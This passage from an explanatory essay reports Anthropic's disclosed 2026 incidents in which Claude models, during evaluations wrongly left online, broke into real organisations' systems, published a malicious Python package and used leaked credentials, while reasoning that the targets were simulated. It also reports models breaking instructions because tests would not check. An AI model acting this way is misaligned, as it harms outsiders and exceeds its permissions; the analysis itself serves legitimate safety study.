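But jailbreaks are a severe test. Attackers can try thousands of prompts and keep the one that works, so a success shows that a disposition has gaps but not how large they are. People also fall for confidence tricks, even though they didn't learn honesty or kindness as narrow rules. Jailbreaks do show that refusing harmful requests under ordinary conditions is poor evidence for any one of a good character, a narrow rule or a real aversion to harm, since all three would produce it.

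### Models that attacked real systems

The most serious recent evidence comes from accidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and it later found a fourth incident. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find hidden text. The model was told it had no internet access, but the people running the exercise had mistakenly left it connected.

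In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public software library that most Python programmers use. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and all of them apparently belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked login details, which the model used to enter a company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet around it as a simulation.

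In its first report, Anthropic largely accepted such statements and blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty set-up. In September, it withdrew that interpretation and said it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now describes the behaviour as misaligned, citing the models' biased reasoning about the evidence and reckless willingness to keep pursuing the task.

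The models in these incidents may have had a poor concept of harm and seen nothing wrong with attacking a real company. Or they may have had a good concept of harm but falsely believed that the company wasn't real, in which case they would stop once they understood that it was. To find out which explanation was right, Anthropic edited the records of three incidents and let the same models continue from the edited versions.

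| Model | What Anthropic changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | More often said it might be real (88% against 11%), but went ahead about as often as before (around 45%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
| Internal research model | Inserted the thought that its surroundings were real | Stopped every time, compared with 5.5% without any change |
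| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added signs that the company was real | Kept engaging with its system about as often (67% against 69%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice forbidding access | Engaged 23% of the time, mostly just reading |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a firm prohibition from the operator | Never engaged |

None of this suggests that the models lacked a concept of harm to outsiders, since all three stopped, or nearly stopped, when the edits left no room for doubt. Claude Opus 4.7 comes closest to a plain case of faulty belief, because it recognised that the company was real but assumed the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. This assumption was still careless, since the model almost never asked who had given permission.

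Mistaken belief is a weaker explanation for Claude Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model could interpret the evidence correctly. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted only about 1% of them that way. Its stated confidence also changed under questioning. In one case, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1 or 2% when asked why it was going ahead anyway. In 56% of the cases where it had admitted some risk and was asked this question, it went back to saying it was certain the target was not real. It stopped or scaled back in 7% of them.

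Someone who cares about not harming strangers will refuse to point a gun at them even without being sure it's loaded. Claude Mythos 5 went ahead despite doubts that should have stopped it, and its beliefs seem to have shifted to suit the task. So the problem was probably less the concept or the evidence than how they affected the model's actions. Anthropic also found some signs of hidden doubts in the model's internal activity, but it considers that evidence weak.

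This case separates two dispositions that fit ordinary safety data equally well, avoiding harm to people and avoiding harm that the model has already acknowledged. They lead to different behaviour when the evidence is mixed and admitting the harm would mean giving up the task. A model with the first disposition investigates or stops, while a model with the second finds a reason to think that nobody will get hurt. Claude Mythos 5 behaved much more like the second. The internal research model showed more concern, and when Anthropic offered it a way to abandon the exercise without penalty, it always took the offer soon after its original target had disappeared.

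Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in the training. Its classifier flagged mild versions of such reasoning in about 2 to 3% of Claude Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, and the rate didn't rise during training. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model noticed that it was breaking an instruction and went ahead because the tests wouldn't check for it, while in only 0.5% did it claim that nothing was real.

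In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models took these actions only after saying, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, which makes their rates hard to interpret. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. In another simulation, modelled on a real attack by OpenAI's models, none of the production models Anthropic tested carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed tasks carried it out in 38% of runs.
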